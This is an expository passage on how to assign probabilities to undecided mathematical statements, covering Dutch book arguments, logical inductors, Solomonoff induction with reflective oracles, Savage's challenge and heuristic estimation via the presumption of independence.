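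Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this idea to defend the ordinary rules of probability, in works published in the 1930s. If a person's prices break those rules, a bookmaker can offer them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, a person who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, will spend $1.20 and get back $1.

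Applied to mathematical sentences, the argument leads to too strong a conclusion. A bookmaker who has divided 7614829 by 271 can sell the walker a ticket on "7614829 is prime" for 24 cents, knowing that it will never pay. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't to make a sure profit. To be safe from every bookmaker, a person would have to know all such facts, so their credence in every decidable sentence would again be 0 or 1.

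*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the argument but weakens the bookmakers. They can use only strategies that an algorithm can write down in polynomial time, and they succeed only if they make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the resulting theory as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

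### The market and its traders

The theory describes a market that opens on day 1 and never closes, while a deductive process produces a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

The market is a computable procedure that sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ on every day n. One share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price P_n(φ) is a reasoner's credence in φ on day n, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

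A trader is a strategy that turns the history of prices into orders for the day. It is efficient if an algorithm can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "1+1=2" is priced at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one share of the conjecture, at a net cost of $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Selling the conjecture can be reasonable even if it is probably true, because 98 cents may still be too high a price.

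A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. It can't buy ten shares at every price below 50 cents and sell ten at every price from 50 cents up. It must switch gradually from buying to selling over some range of prices, however narrow, so at some price in that range it neither buys nor sells. Without this rule there might be no stable prices, especially for sentences that refer to their own price.

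A trader's holdings are hard to value while nobody knows which sentences are true. For each day n, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published by then and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They call each such marking a world. The holdings have a definite value in each world, and these values are the trader's plausible net worth on day n. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken across all days, are bounded below but not above.

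The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 100. The trader's account then changes as follows.

| Day | Total spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
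|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | $49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The account never falls below −$49.50 and grows forever, so the trader exploits the market. The same purchases would not exploit a market in a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes, because there would always be a world in which all the shares were worthless and the losses grew by 50 cents a day.

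A trader can profit even from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and that φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 together. After the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. So even a sentence like "there are no odd perfect numbers", on which a bet might never pay out, can be mispriced because its price is inconsistent with other prices in the market.

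### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The construction has three steps.

1. Take any one trader. On day n, search for prices at which its orders for that day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the orders are continuous: between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither. Its gains over all days then add up to less than $1.
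2. List all efficient traders, give each a range of budgets that cap its losses, and merge them into one large trader. Traders further down the list, and larger budgets, get smaller weights. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the merged trader does too.
3. Each day, set the prices against the merged trader.

Since the merged trader can't gain as much as $1, no efficient trader exploits these prices. The search is far too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use.

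### Guarantees for one fixed sentence

Some consequences of the criterion concern a single sentence. Its price converges, meaning that it settles towards some limit as the days pass. If the price kept swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, and gain at least 20 cents a round. (The trader has to keep its stakes down. If it bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, every round might end in profit, but its possible losses would have no floor.)

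The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The price of a theorem tends to 1, and the price of a refutable sentence tends to 0. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. If the limiting prices broke any of these rules, some trader could exploit the violation. For example, if the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 10 cents every day.

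Sentences that the theory can't decide have a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence sank towards 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share once the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it fell below 25, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar, and since no proof ever refutes the sentence, there would always be a world in which all of them pay out. In a market based on the standard axioms of set theory, the continuum hypothesis therefore settles at a price strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a constant.

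For a decidable sentence, these results are much weaker. They imply only that the price eventually approaches 0 or 1. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner could achieve that by giving every sentence probability 0, searching through all proofs, and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Nothing so far favours 0.24 over 0.64 as a price for "7614829 is prime" before anyone has tried dividing by 271.

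### Guarantees for lists of sentences

The more striking theorems concern the price on day n of the nth sentence in an efficiently computable sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … By that day there has been time to write the sentence down, but perhaps not nearly enough to decide it.

The simplest of these theorems is provability induction. If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, and if every sentence is refutable, it tends to 0. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the theory can't prove this in general. The theory can still prove each single case, such as "on input 10 the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", by running the program. If the run on input n takes 10^n days, the proof for input 10 arrives on day ten billion, and the delay grows with each later input. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1.

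This is because a trader can wait. It buys one share when the price of the day's sentence is below, say, 95 cents, holds it until the proof arrives, and then looks for the next cheap sentence. Each round earns at least 5 cents and risks less than $1. If cheap sentences kept appearing, the profits would grow without limit, however long each round took. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

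The theorem matches sentence n with day n, but this matters little. The sentences in even positions form an efficiently computable sequence, and so do those in odd positions. Applying the theorem to both sequences shows that the prices also become accurate at a rate of two sentences a day, and the same argument works for any polynomial rate.

### Digits of π that nobody can compute in time

Provability induction does not apply to a sequence that mixes true and false sentences unpredictably. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the nth sentence is "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the usual version of the function, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The sentences are short and decidable, but settling them soon takes an extremely long time.

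To define when such a sequence looks random, they use betting weights. A weighting assigns each sentence φ_i a number w_i between 0 and 1, which an efficient algorithm may base on the prices up to day i, and the weights must add up to infinity. Write t_i = 1 if φ_i is a theorem and t_i = 0 otherwise. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

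(w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n) → p.

The theorem is that if a fraction p of the sentences φ_n are true, and no efficient method of picking sentences finds an infinite selection with a different share of truths, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If the price kept falling below p − ε, a trader could buy whenever it did. About a fraction p of its shares would pay out, so it would gain at least ε per share on average. The trader has to hold at most one share in undecided sentences at a time, so that a long wait for answers can't ruin it.

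The price of "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents if no efficient weighting can predict these digits. When a digit becomes known, the price of its sentence moves from about 10 cents to $0 or $1. Provability induction is the special case in which p, the frequency of true sentences, is 1.

The theorem also applies to satisfiability. Suppose an efficient program lists larger and larger formulas without end, 70% of them are satisfiable in the long run, and no efficient weighting picks out a selection with a different share. Then the price of "the nth formula is satisfiable" on day n tends to 0.7.

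### Calibration, and a sequence that seems to refute it

A logical inductor is also calibrated, with a qualification. Suppose we take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and keep those whose price on their own day lies between a and b, giving less weight to prices near a or b so that the selection is continuous. Suppose also that the kept sentences have infinite total weight. By the theorem of recurring calibration, if the weighted share of truths among them converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

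Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can cheat. If too few of the sentences at 0.8 are turning out true, adding some obvious truths at 0.8 will bring up the average. Recurring unbiasedness closes this loophole by allowing any weighting of the kind defined above. The weighted average error,

(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)) / (w₁ + … + w_n),

tends to 0 if it converges, and otherwise returns arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If an efficient algorithm can recognise the obvious truths, it can give them weight 1 and everything else weight 0. The average error on that selection would then stay at −0.2, which the theorem forbids.

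We need the qualification about settling down because of sequences like the one Garrabrant and colleagues call "clusters". The first sentence in the sequence is "digit number Ack(1,1) of π is even". The next ten are all "digit number Ack(2,2) of π is even", the next hundred make the same claim about digit number Ack(3,3), and so on, with each cluster ten times the size of the one before. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price every late sentence at 50 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that the digits for the first five clusters are even, odd, even, even and odd, and that the reasoner prices every sentence at 50 cents from the start.

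| Cluster | Sentences in it | Truth value | True sentences so far | Share true so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 1,101 of 1,111 | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 1,101 of 11,111 | 10% |

The latest cluster always makes up about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so the share of truths keeps swinging from about 10% or lower to about 90% or higher. The reasoner looks perfectly calibrated at sentence 20, when 10 of the 20 sentences are true, and again at sentence 2,202. At nearly all other times it looks very badly calibrated. It still satisfies recurring calibration, because the share of truths keeps returning to 50%.

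Garrabrant and colleagues reject the alternative of judging the reasoner by conditional probabilities, which should be near 1 for the rest of a cluster given that its first sentence is true. Their reason is that people usually want the plain credence in a sentence, before any of the earlier answers are known. Recovering it from conditional credences would require combining them over all 2^(n−1) possible patterns of earlier answers, and the small errors in so many terms would swamp the result.

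A better test takes into account when the answers arrive. If a weighting selects sentences so far apart that an algorithm can work out the truth of each one before the market has to price the next, the theorem of unbiasedness from feedback guarantees that the average error converges to 0, even if the frequencies never settle. In "clusters", such a weighting picks one sentence and then skips ahead until someone could have computed its digit. A stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom sequences uses the same idea, and considers only weightings that place a limited total weight on sentences while the answers are still outstanding. The ten thousand sentences of the fifth cluster share one outcome, so they amount to a single coin toss. Under these weightings, "clusters" behaves like a series of such tosses, and its prices do tend to 50 cents if the digits are unpredictable.

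A bad calibration record is thus weak evidence against a credence when the cases share a common cause. Likewise, if one hidden fact settles thousands of the formulas used to test a predictor, those formulas provide far less evidence about the predictor's credences than the same number of independent formulas would.

### Sequences in place of an instance distribution

An optimal polynomial-time estimator has to do well on average over a given instance distribution, but a logical inductor has no such distribution. Traders choose which sentences to bet on, and every efficiently computable sequence that contains a sentence tests that sentence's price. This changes the conclusion in two cases that were problems for the frequency view.

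Suppose the only question for size k is whether the digit of π at position 10^k is odd. A constant credence of 0 scores better than 1/2 whenever the digit is even. But a trader who acts on that credence by selling, each day, a share that pays $1 if the digit is odd, at a price of 50 cents, gains 50 cents on each even digit and loses 50 cents on each odd one. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the trader's cumulative losses have no bound, so the trader does not exploit the market. If no efficient weighting can find a pattern, the price tends to 50 cents, so the market keeps an intermediate credence even in a class with only one question of each size.

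The other case is the wrongly patched estimator for the hard-core problem, which is optimal even though it gives credence 1 to a false answer whenever the hidden string is all zeros. But an efficient algorithm can write out one of these false sentences for every length k, and each sentence is refutable, so by provability induction their prices must tend to 0. A trader would exploit a market that repeated the patched estimator's mistake at every length.

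The prices of related sentences must also be consistent with each other. If the theory proves, for each n, that exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices on day n must add up to nearly 1 for large n. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to any linear relation that an efficient algorithm can list. In one of their examples, exactly three of every seven sentences are true, and it is hard to tell which three. The price of one sentence may fall to 0 after a refutation while the price of another rises because a likely sentence implies it, but the total stays near 3.

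Something similar happens to the reference class problem. A sentence belongs to many sequences, which may have different frequencies, but it has only one price on any given day. If two pseudorandom sequences share infinitely many sentences in the same positions, the prices of those sentences tend to both frequencies, so the frequencies must be equal. If the sequences share only one sentence, however, their frequencies can be 0.7 and 0.3, and the theorems do not determine which of these the sentence's price should match.

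### How much this settles about one credence

All these guarantees hold in the limit. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that prices become accurate "in a timely manner", they mean that for every margin of error ε there is some day N after which P_n(φ_n) stays within ε of the right value. The guarantees include no bound on N.

For single sentences, they prove that no algorithm can compute a general bound. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the price must exceed 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller values of ε and looks for a day after the bound when the price is at most 1 − ε. A theorem has a proof, and a sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below 1, so exactly one of the searches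 succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory rich enough to describe computations.

Another theorem is stronger evidence against the idea that the criterion determines the credence in a single sentence. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day, after which a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion.

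To prove this, suppose an efficient trader exploits the altered market. A copy of that trader can trade in the original market with the altered prices stored in its memory, acting as if it had seen them. After the last altered day, both traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their accounts differ by a fixed amount from then on. The copy's possible losses therefore stay bounded and its possible gains unbounded, which means it exploits the original market. The same argument works in the other direction.

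The deductive process publishes a refutation of "7614829 is prime" on some particular day. Only finitely many days come before it, so a logical inductor could price the sentence at 99 cents on all of them, or at 1 cent, or at 24. Every decidable sentence has a finite waiting period like this, which is when an intermediate credence would be useful, and the criterion doesn't constrain the price of any one sentence during that period. This is because exploitation requires unlimited profit, and bets of limited size on one sentence over a limited time can win only a limited amount. For the same reason, losing a single bet doesn't make the walker exploitable.

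Garrabrant and colleagues respond to the objection that their theorems concern sequences and not sentences. They say they use sequences to show that a sentence has a reasonable probability relative to the sentences around it. Take the claim that a certain program outputs 17 on input 32. It belongs to several sequences of claims: that the program outputs 17 on input n, that it outputs n on input 32, and that its output on input n exceeds n. Each sequence constrains the market's prices, and they hope that together these constraints will make the price of the original claim sensible before anyone can run the program.

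This is a good reason to trust a price in a market that has done well on many neighbouring sentences. If someone moved the price of that one claim from 10 cents to 90, it would clash with the other prices, and a trader could profit from the mismatch. But the profit would be limited, and the criterion tolerates limited profits. The reply therefore supports an expectation about the price, but it doesn't show that any particular price is a mistake.

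The explicit construction does produce a definite price for each sentence on each day, but that price depends on arbitrary choices. Each trader's weight depends on its place in the list, and the daily search stops at the first suitable prices it finds, so a different ordering can give different prices. There is also no obvious way to direct the algorithm's effort towards one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, adds that the mechanism by which a logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The record of trades might be the only explanation available for why a formula is priced at 70 cents.

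### Calibration when every answer arrives at once

The exception for "clusters" arises because the market must price many sentences before it learns whether the earlier ones were true. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a forecaster that faces no such delay, because it predicts a sequence of bits and sees each bit before it predicts the next.

Ray Solomonoff's original method, from the 1960s, combines a vast class of hypotheses about where the bits come from, giving more weight to those with short descriptions. In Kusum's version, the hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it. For each hypothesis, the forecaster gives every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, so no hypothesis can outperform the forecaster by more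 than a constant factor, however long the sequence.

Let p_t be the forecast that bit t is 1, let α_t be the bit itself, and let w_t be a weight between 0 and 1 that a program computes from p_t. Write W_n for the sum of the first n weights. Kusum proves that if W_n grows without limit, then

(w₁(α₁ − p₁) + … + w_n(α_n − p_n)) / W_n → 0.

This holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. Putting the weights on forecasts between a and b gives calibration, meaning that the weighted share of 1s among those forecasts ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it. Kusum contrasts this with logical inductors, for which convergence requires a condition on feedback.

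The proof uses the fact that a persistent bias would let a rival hypothesis predict better than the forecaster. Suppose the forecasts near 0.7 are usually too low. A rival can copy the forecaster but multiply the probability of each possible bit x by 1 + y × w_t × (x − p_t), for some small y. With y = 0.1, w_t = 1 and p_t = 0.7, the probability of a 1 rises from 0.7 to 0.721 and that of a 0 falls from 0.3 to 0.279. A program can compute the rival from the forecaster's own predictions, so the rival belongs to the class of hypotheses, and its total advantage (measured in logarithms of probability) can't exceed some constant A. It follows that the average bias is at most A/(y × W_n) + y, where W_n is the total weight. If A were 100, y were 0.05 and W_n were 100,000, the bound would be 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. Smaller values of y eventually give tighter bounds. Unlike the theorems on logical inductors,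 this argument gives a bound at every finite stage, although A depends on y and on the encoding of programs.

On "clusters", the forecaster would see the first answer in each cluster and could apply it to the rest. Kusum proves that if a computable rule correctly predicts an infinite selection of the bits, the forecasts for those bits tend to certainty. The rule "repeat the previous bit, except at the start of a cluster" is computable, so the forecasts inside the clusters approach 0 or 1 and the large swings in calibration disappear.

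The same theorem limits how much the result can explain about credence in mathematical sentences. The digits of π are computable and this forecaster has unlimited computing time, so its forecasts tend to certainty at the start of each cluster as well. Its intermediate credences eventually disappear on any computable sequence of truth values and can persist only on uncomputable ones. The theorem shows how much prompt feedback helps calibration, but it does not explain why someone with limited time should give a remote digit of π an even chance of being odd.

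A single forecast is also as unconstrained here as a single price is in a logical inductor. Later in the paper, Kusum alters the forecaster so that it can store information about all the other hypotheses. The altered version replaces only the forecast directly after the first 0 in a sequence. The new forecast is 1/3 + q/3, where q is the probability that some other hypothesis gives to a 1 at some other point, so it is unrelated to the bit it is supposed to predict. The altered forecaster still gives every string at least a third of the probability it had before, and its long-run averages and calibration stay the same because only one forecast changes along any sequence.

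## The third position: a credence is a judgement about the one sentence

An optimal estimator or a logical inductor can satisfy its definition while giving "7614829 is prime" any credence at all before someone finds a factor. People who hold the third position think this misses the purpose of a credence, which is to guide someone who has to make a decision about this sentence now. They see a credence of 0.24 as a judgement about 7614829, which is good if it fits the reasons for and against that number being prime, and those reasons can include a frequency.

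### Savage's challenge

Savage, whose axioms had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised the example of π in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than they could win. Savage thought it sensible to violate the theory in this case. He asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

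Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth $1, and computing the digit first is worth up to $9 more. A person should therefore compute the digit if that costs less than $9 and guess if it costs more. This advice depends on the credence of 1/10. The theory permits only credences of 0 or 1, so a person who satisfies it must already be certain of the right digit, and computing it is worth nothing to them.

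A paradox might arise because working out whether a computation is worth the effort also takes effort. Someone could then ask whether that extra effort is worthwhile, and so on without end.

### Asking less of the agent

Ian Hacking answered in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. A person can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have not yet put the two together. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with possibility as far as the person knows. The walker who would pay 24 cents for a ticket on "7614829 is prime" is sure to lose the money, but knows nothing that reveals the loss. On Hacking's account, the price is reasonable until the walker divides the number by 271 and finds no remainder.

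The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities of this kind "dynamic" because they can change through thought alone. In chess, one of his examples, the position on the board determines who wins with best play, yet a player's credence that White will win can change as the player analyses it. Good advised maximising expected gain after allowing for the time and effort spent thinking, and he accepted that people have to use judgement to decide when to stop. This ends the regress in practice but gives no rule for where to end it.

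Haim Gaifman gave the idea a more exact form in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). At any time the agent considers a limited stock of sentences and a limited set of logical connections among them, and the laws of probability apply only within that stock. Suppose the agent considers the sentences "7614829 is prime" and "271 divides 7614829", and the fact that they can't both be true. If the credence in the first is 0.64, the credence in the second can be at most 0.36. Once the agent also considers the multiplication 271 × 28099 = 7614829, the first credence must become 0 and the second 1.

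All three replies keep a personal probability for the single sentence, but they leave little ground for criticising it. A walker who has tried no divisions and gives "7614829 is prime" a credence of 0.99 is still coherent if the stock of sentences is small enough. An agent who never puts two facts together can't be incoherent. Something besides coherence has to explain why 0.24 is a better judgement than 0.99.

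Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the problem of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn from thinking or computing alone. There and in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), they consider three strategies. One, used by Hacking and Gaifman, relaxes the rule that a person with credences in some sentences must also have coherent credences in everything built from them. Another replaces the mathematical constant with a random quantity. Seidenfeld and his coauthors favour the third, which accepts that the person is incoherent and measures the degree of incoherence.

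### The Statistician's Stooge

Good invented the "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who sees all the evidence and passes on only part of it, so that the statistician can analyse it by standard methods. In the mathematical version, the statistician is unsure of the value of a constant, and the stooge finds a random process with an unknown parameter equal to that constant. The statistician then estimates the parameter from data.

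Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane illustrate this by estimating 2/π from random samples. One way to produce the samples is to drop a needle on a floor of parallel boards, each as wide as the needle is long. The needle lands across a crack with probability 2/π, about 0.6366. Someone drops the needle 1,000 times and tells a statistician that there were, say, 640 "successes", without explaining what they are. If the statistician initially considered every success rate equally likely, the estimate is now 641/1,002, about 0.640, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The statistician's credence that the unknown rate exceeds 0.65 is about 25%.

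These are ordinary probabilities and obey every rule. If the stooge now reveals that the unknown rate is 2/π, the statistician seems to have a respectable credence of 25% in the false mathematical sentence "2/π is greater than 0.65".

They object that the substitute leaves out what the statistician knows about the constant. Anyone who knows that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15 can deduce that 2/π lies between 0.6349 and 0.6369, so the 25% should be 0. It would take over 900,000 drops of the needle to bring the standard deviation down to 0.0005, about the precision of that school knowledge. Rational people are supposed to use all their evidence, and the method works only because the stooge withholds some.

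The statistician could use the school knowledge from the start and consider only rates between 0.6349 and 0.6369. But the definition of π also implies narrower bounds, and ultimately the exact value. A statistician who draws every consequence is left with only one rate, so throwing the needle provides no further information. Drawing only some of the consequences brings back Savage's original problem, because the theory does not specify how many are enough.

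The frequency reading of credence similarly replaces "7614829 is prime" with "a random number of about this size is prime". The figure of 0.06 is correct for the substitute, but it leaves out the walker's knowledge that the number is odd. The stooge's substitution is safer because the rate at which needles cross cracks is 2/π, so more drops bring the estimate closer to the constant, whereas more random numbers only bring the estimate closer to the frequency of primes, which is neither 0 nor 1. A defender of the first position can answer by narrowing the class of numbers whenever the walker notices something relevant. But then the walker's judgement about what is relevant to this number determines the class, as the third position maintains.

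### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues offer their remaining strategy as a modest proposal. In 1999 they had introduced "rates of incoherence", which compare the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets. Suppose a person gives each of the ten possible values of a remote digit a credence of 0.15. A bookmaker can sell that person ten tickets, one for each value, that each pay $1 if correct. The bookmaker collects $1.50 and pays out only $1, a sure profit of 5 cents a ticket. With credences of 0.1 the profit disappears, unless the bookmaker has computed the digit.

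This gives a person a reason to make their credences more coherent without requiring full coherence. It is less helpful about a single sentence. If we count the loss per ticket, a bookmaker who knows that 7614829 is composite can guarantee a profit equal to the walker's credence in "7614829 is prime". The walker's rate of incoherence therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.64 over 57 correct divisions. A person who tried to keep the rate low at each step would never have started dividing.

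### Estimates from the structure of a statement

More recent work looks for the missing reasons in the statement itself. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. The claim that it turns some 256-bit string into 256 zeros is one fixed sentence. Trying all 2^256 inputs would decide it, but nobody will ever do so. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, estimate the probability that it is true as follows. As far as anyone can see, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Each input then has a 2^(−256) chance of producing all zeros. With 2^256 inputs, on average one succeeds, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

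Every step in this argument is ordinary deduction except the presumption of independence. Under this presumption, if nothing is known about how A and B are related, one multiplies their probabilities and revises the result if a connection turns up. The mathematician Terence Tao stated the same principle in 2012. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls such reasoning deductive estimation.

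Whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) is a famous open question. A number near N is prime with probability 1/ln N, so for x near N, the presumption gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. The expected number of such pairs grows without limit, and a second use of the presumption gives credence 1 that there are infinitely many.

The same reasoning also gives credence 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime, which is false because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. "Chance" is the possibility that some range happens to contain more or fewer primes than expected. "Defeasibility" is the possibility that a new consideration will overturn the estimate. Their probabilities measure only chance, so assigning credence 1 to the twin prime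 conjecture does not mean being willing to bet everything on it.

### A worked estimate and its revisions

The most detailed example concerns Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. When n is 4 and b is no larger than a, the sum lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. For a = 6, this range contains 1,296 numbers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power. If the two properties are unrelated, the chance that some number has both is about 6/1,296, or 0.5%.

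For larger *a*, there are *a* sums and about 0.19*a* fourth powers among *a*⁴ numbers, so the expected number of solutions is about 0.19/*a*². Adding up the chances for every *a* gives a credence of 2.8% that a solution exists. Christiano and colleagues then revise this figure as they notice more about the equation.

| New consideration | Effect | Credence in a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% |
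| Checking a = 6 finds no solution | minus 0.5 points | 2.3% |
| A solution in which a and b share a factor implies a smaller solution | × 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are commoner near the bottom of the range | × 1.18 | 1.7% |
| A fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | × 4/3 | 2.2% |

Checking a = 6 takes one subtraction. The result, 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296, so it is not a fourth power. The last three corrections multiply to about 0.96, so they nearly cancel.

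Checking more cases reduces the credence much faster. If no solution is found with a ≤ A, the expected number of solutions with a > A is about 0.19/A, which is roughly 1 in 10,000 at A = 2,000. Fermat proved that there are no solutions for n = 4.

The method goes badly wrong for n = 3. The expected number of solutions for a given a is now about 0.26/a, and these terms add up to infinity, though very slowly, so the credence that a solution exists is 1. About three solutions should appear with a up to a million. None appears in that range, and the probability of that was only about 5%, so the argument may be wrong. It fails because solutions for different values of a are closely related. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from smaller ones this way. There are no small solutions, so there are none at all,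 and the credence drops from 1 to 0.

In a similar case, the naive estimate was right and Euler was wrong. He conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and a computer search soon afterwards found the smallest: 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

A defender of the first position might say that the 2.8% is a frequency after all. If we replaced the fourth powers with random sets of numbers of the same density, about 2.8% of these sets would contain a solution. Mathematicians use random models of this kind, most famously Harald Cramér's model of the primes. Christiano and colleagues object that each model suits a narrow range of questions, that experts decide informally when it applies, and that it usually needs corrections. Cramér's model, for instance,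 underestimates the density of twin primes by about 30%. The correction uses the fact that all primes but one are odd, along with similar facts for 3, 5 and so on, and nothing in the model indicates which facts to include.

They also explain why a logical inductor would not work instead. It would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above until it had learned from many successes to rely on arguments of that type.

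### A fixed formula near the threshold

The same method applies to a particular 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 853 clauses. If we presume that the clauses are independent, the expected number of solutions is 2^200 × (7/8)^853, or about 55 billion. If we also presume that the assignments are independent, the method gives a credence of practically 1 that the formula is satisfiable, but only about half of random formulas of this size are.

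The second presumption is the faulty one, because solutions come in large groups and many formulas have none. The cavity method, which produced the threshold estimate of 4.267, accounts for correlations of this kind. Neyman lists work by Mézard and Zecchina on random formulas as an existing example of heuristic argument.

So at this stage, even a reasoner who wants to judge this one formula by its own structure would do better to adopt the frequency of 50%. That is consistent with the third position, because a measured frequency is evidence too. But under the third position, the reasoner should also move away from 50% after noticing something about the formula's clauses, even if no one has measured the frequency for formulas with that feature.

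### The search for a general method

Christiano and colleagues want to make such arguments as exact as proofs. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Their hypothetical counterpart, a heuristic estimator, takes a statement and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess based on those arguments. The guesses "need not be calibrated", but they should satisfy several conditions. The estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If the arguments include a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate should be at least 0. Repeating an argument, reordering the arguments or adding an irrelevant one should not change the estimate. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product should be the product of their estimates.

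These rules are easy to break. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B be two hard yes-or-no questions about which nobody can prove anything. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations of answers a credence of 1/2. These credences add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is correct.

In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all their conditions, even for the limited task of estimating how often a small logic circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In one of their examples, the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each earlier gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so treating them as independent gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. But the two gates share an input, and the correct probability is 0.25.

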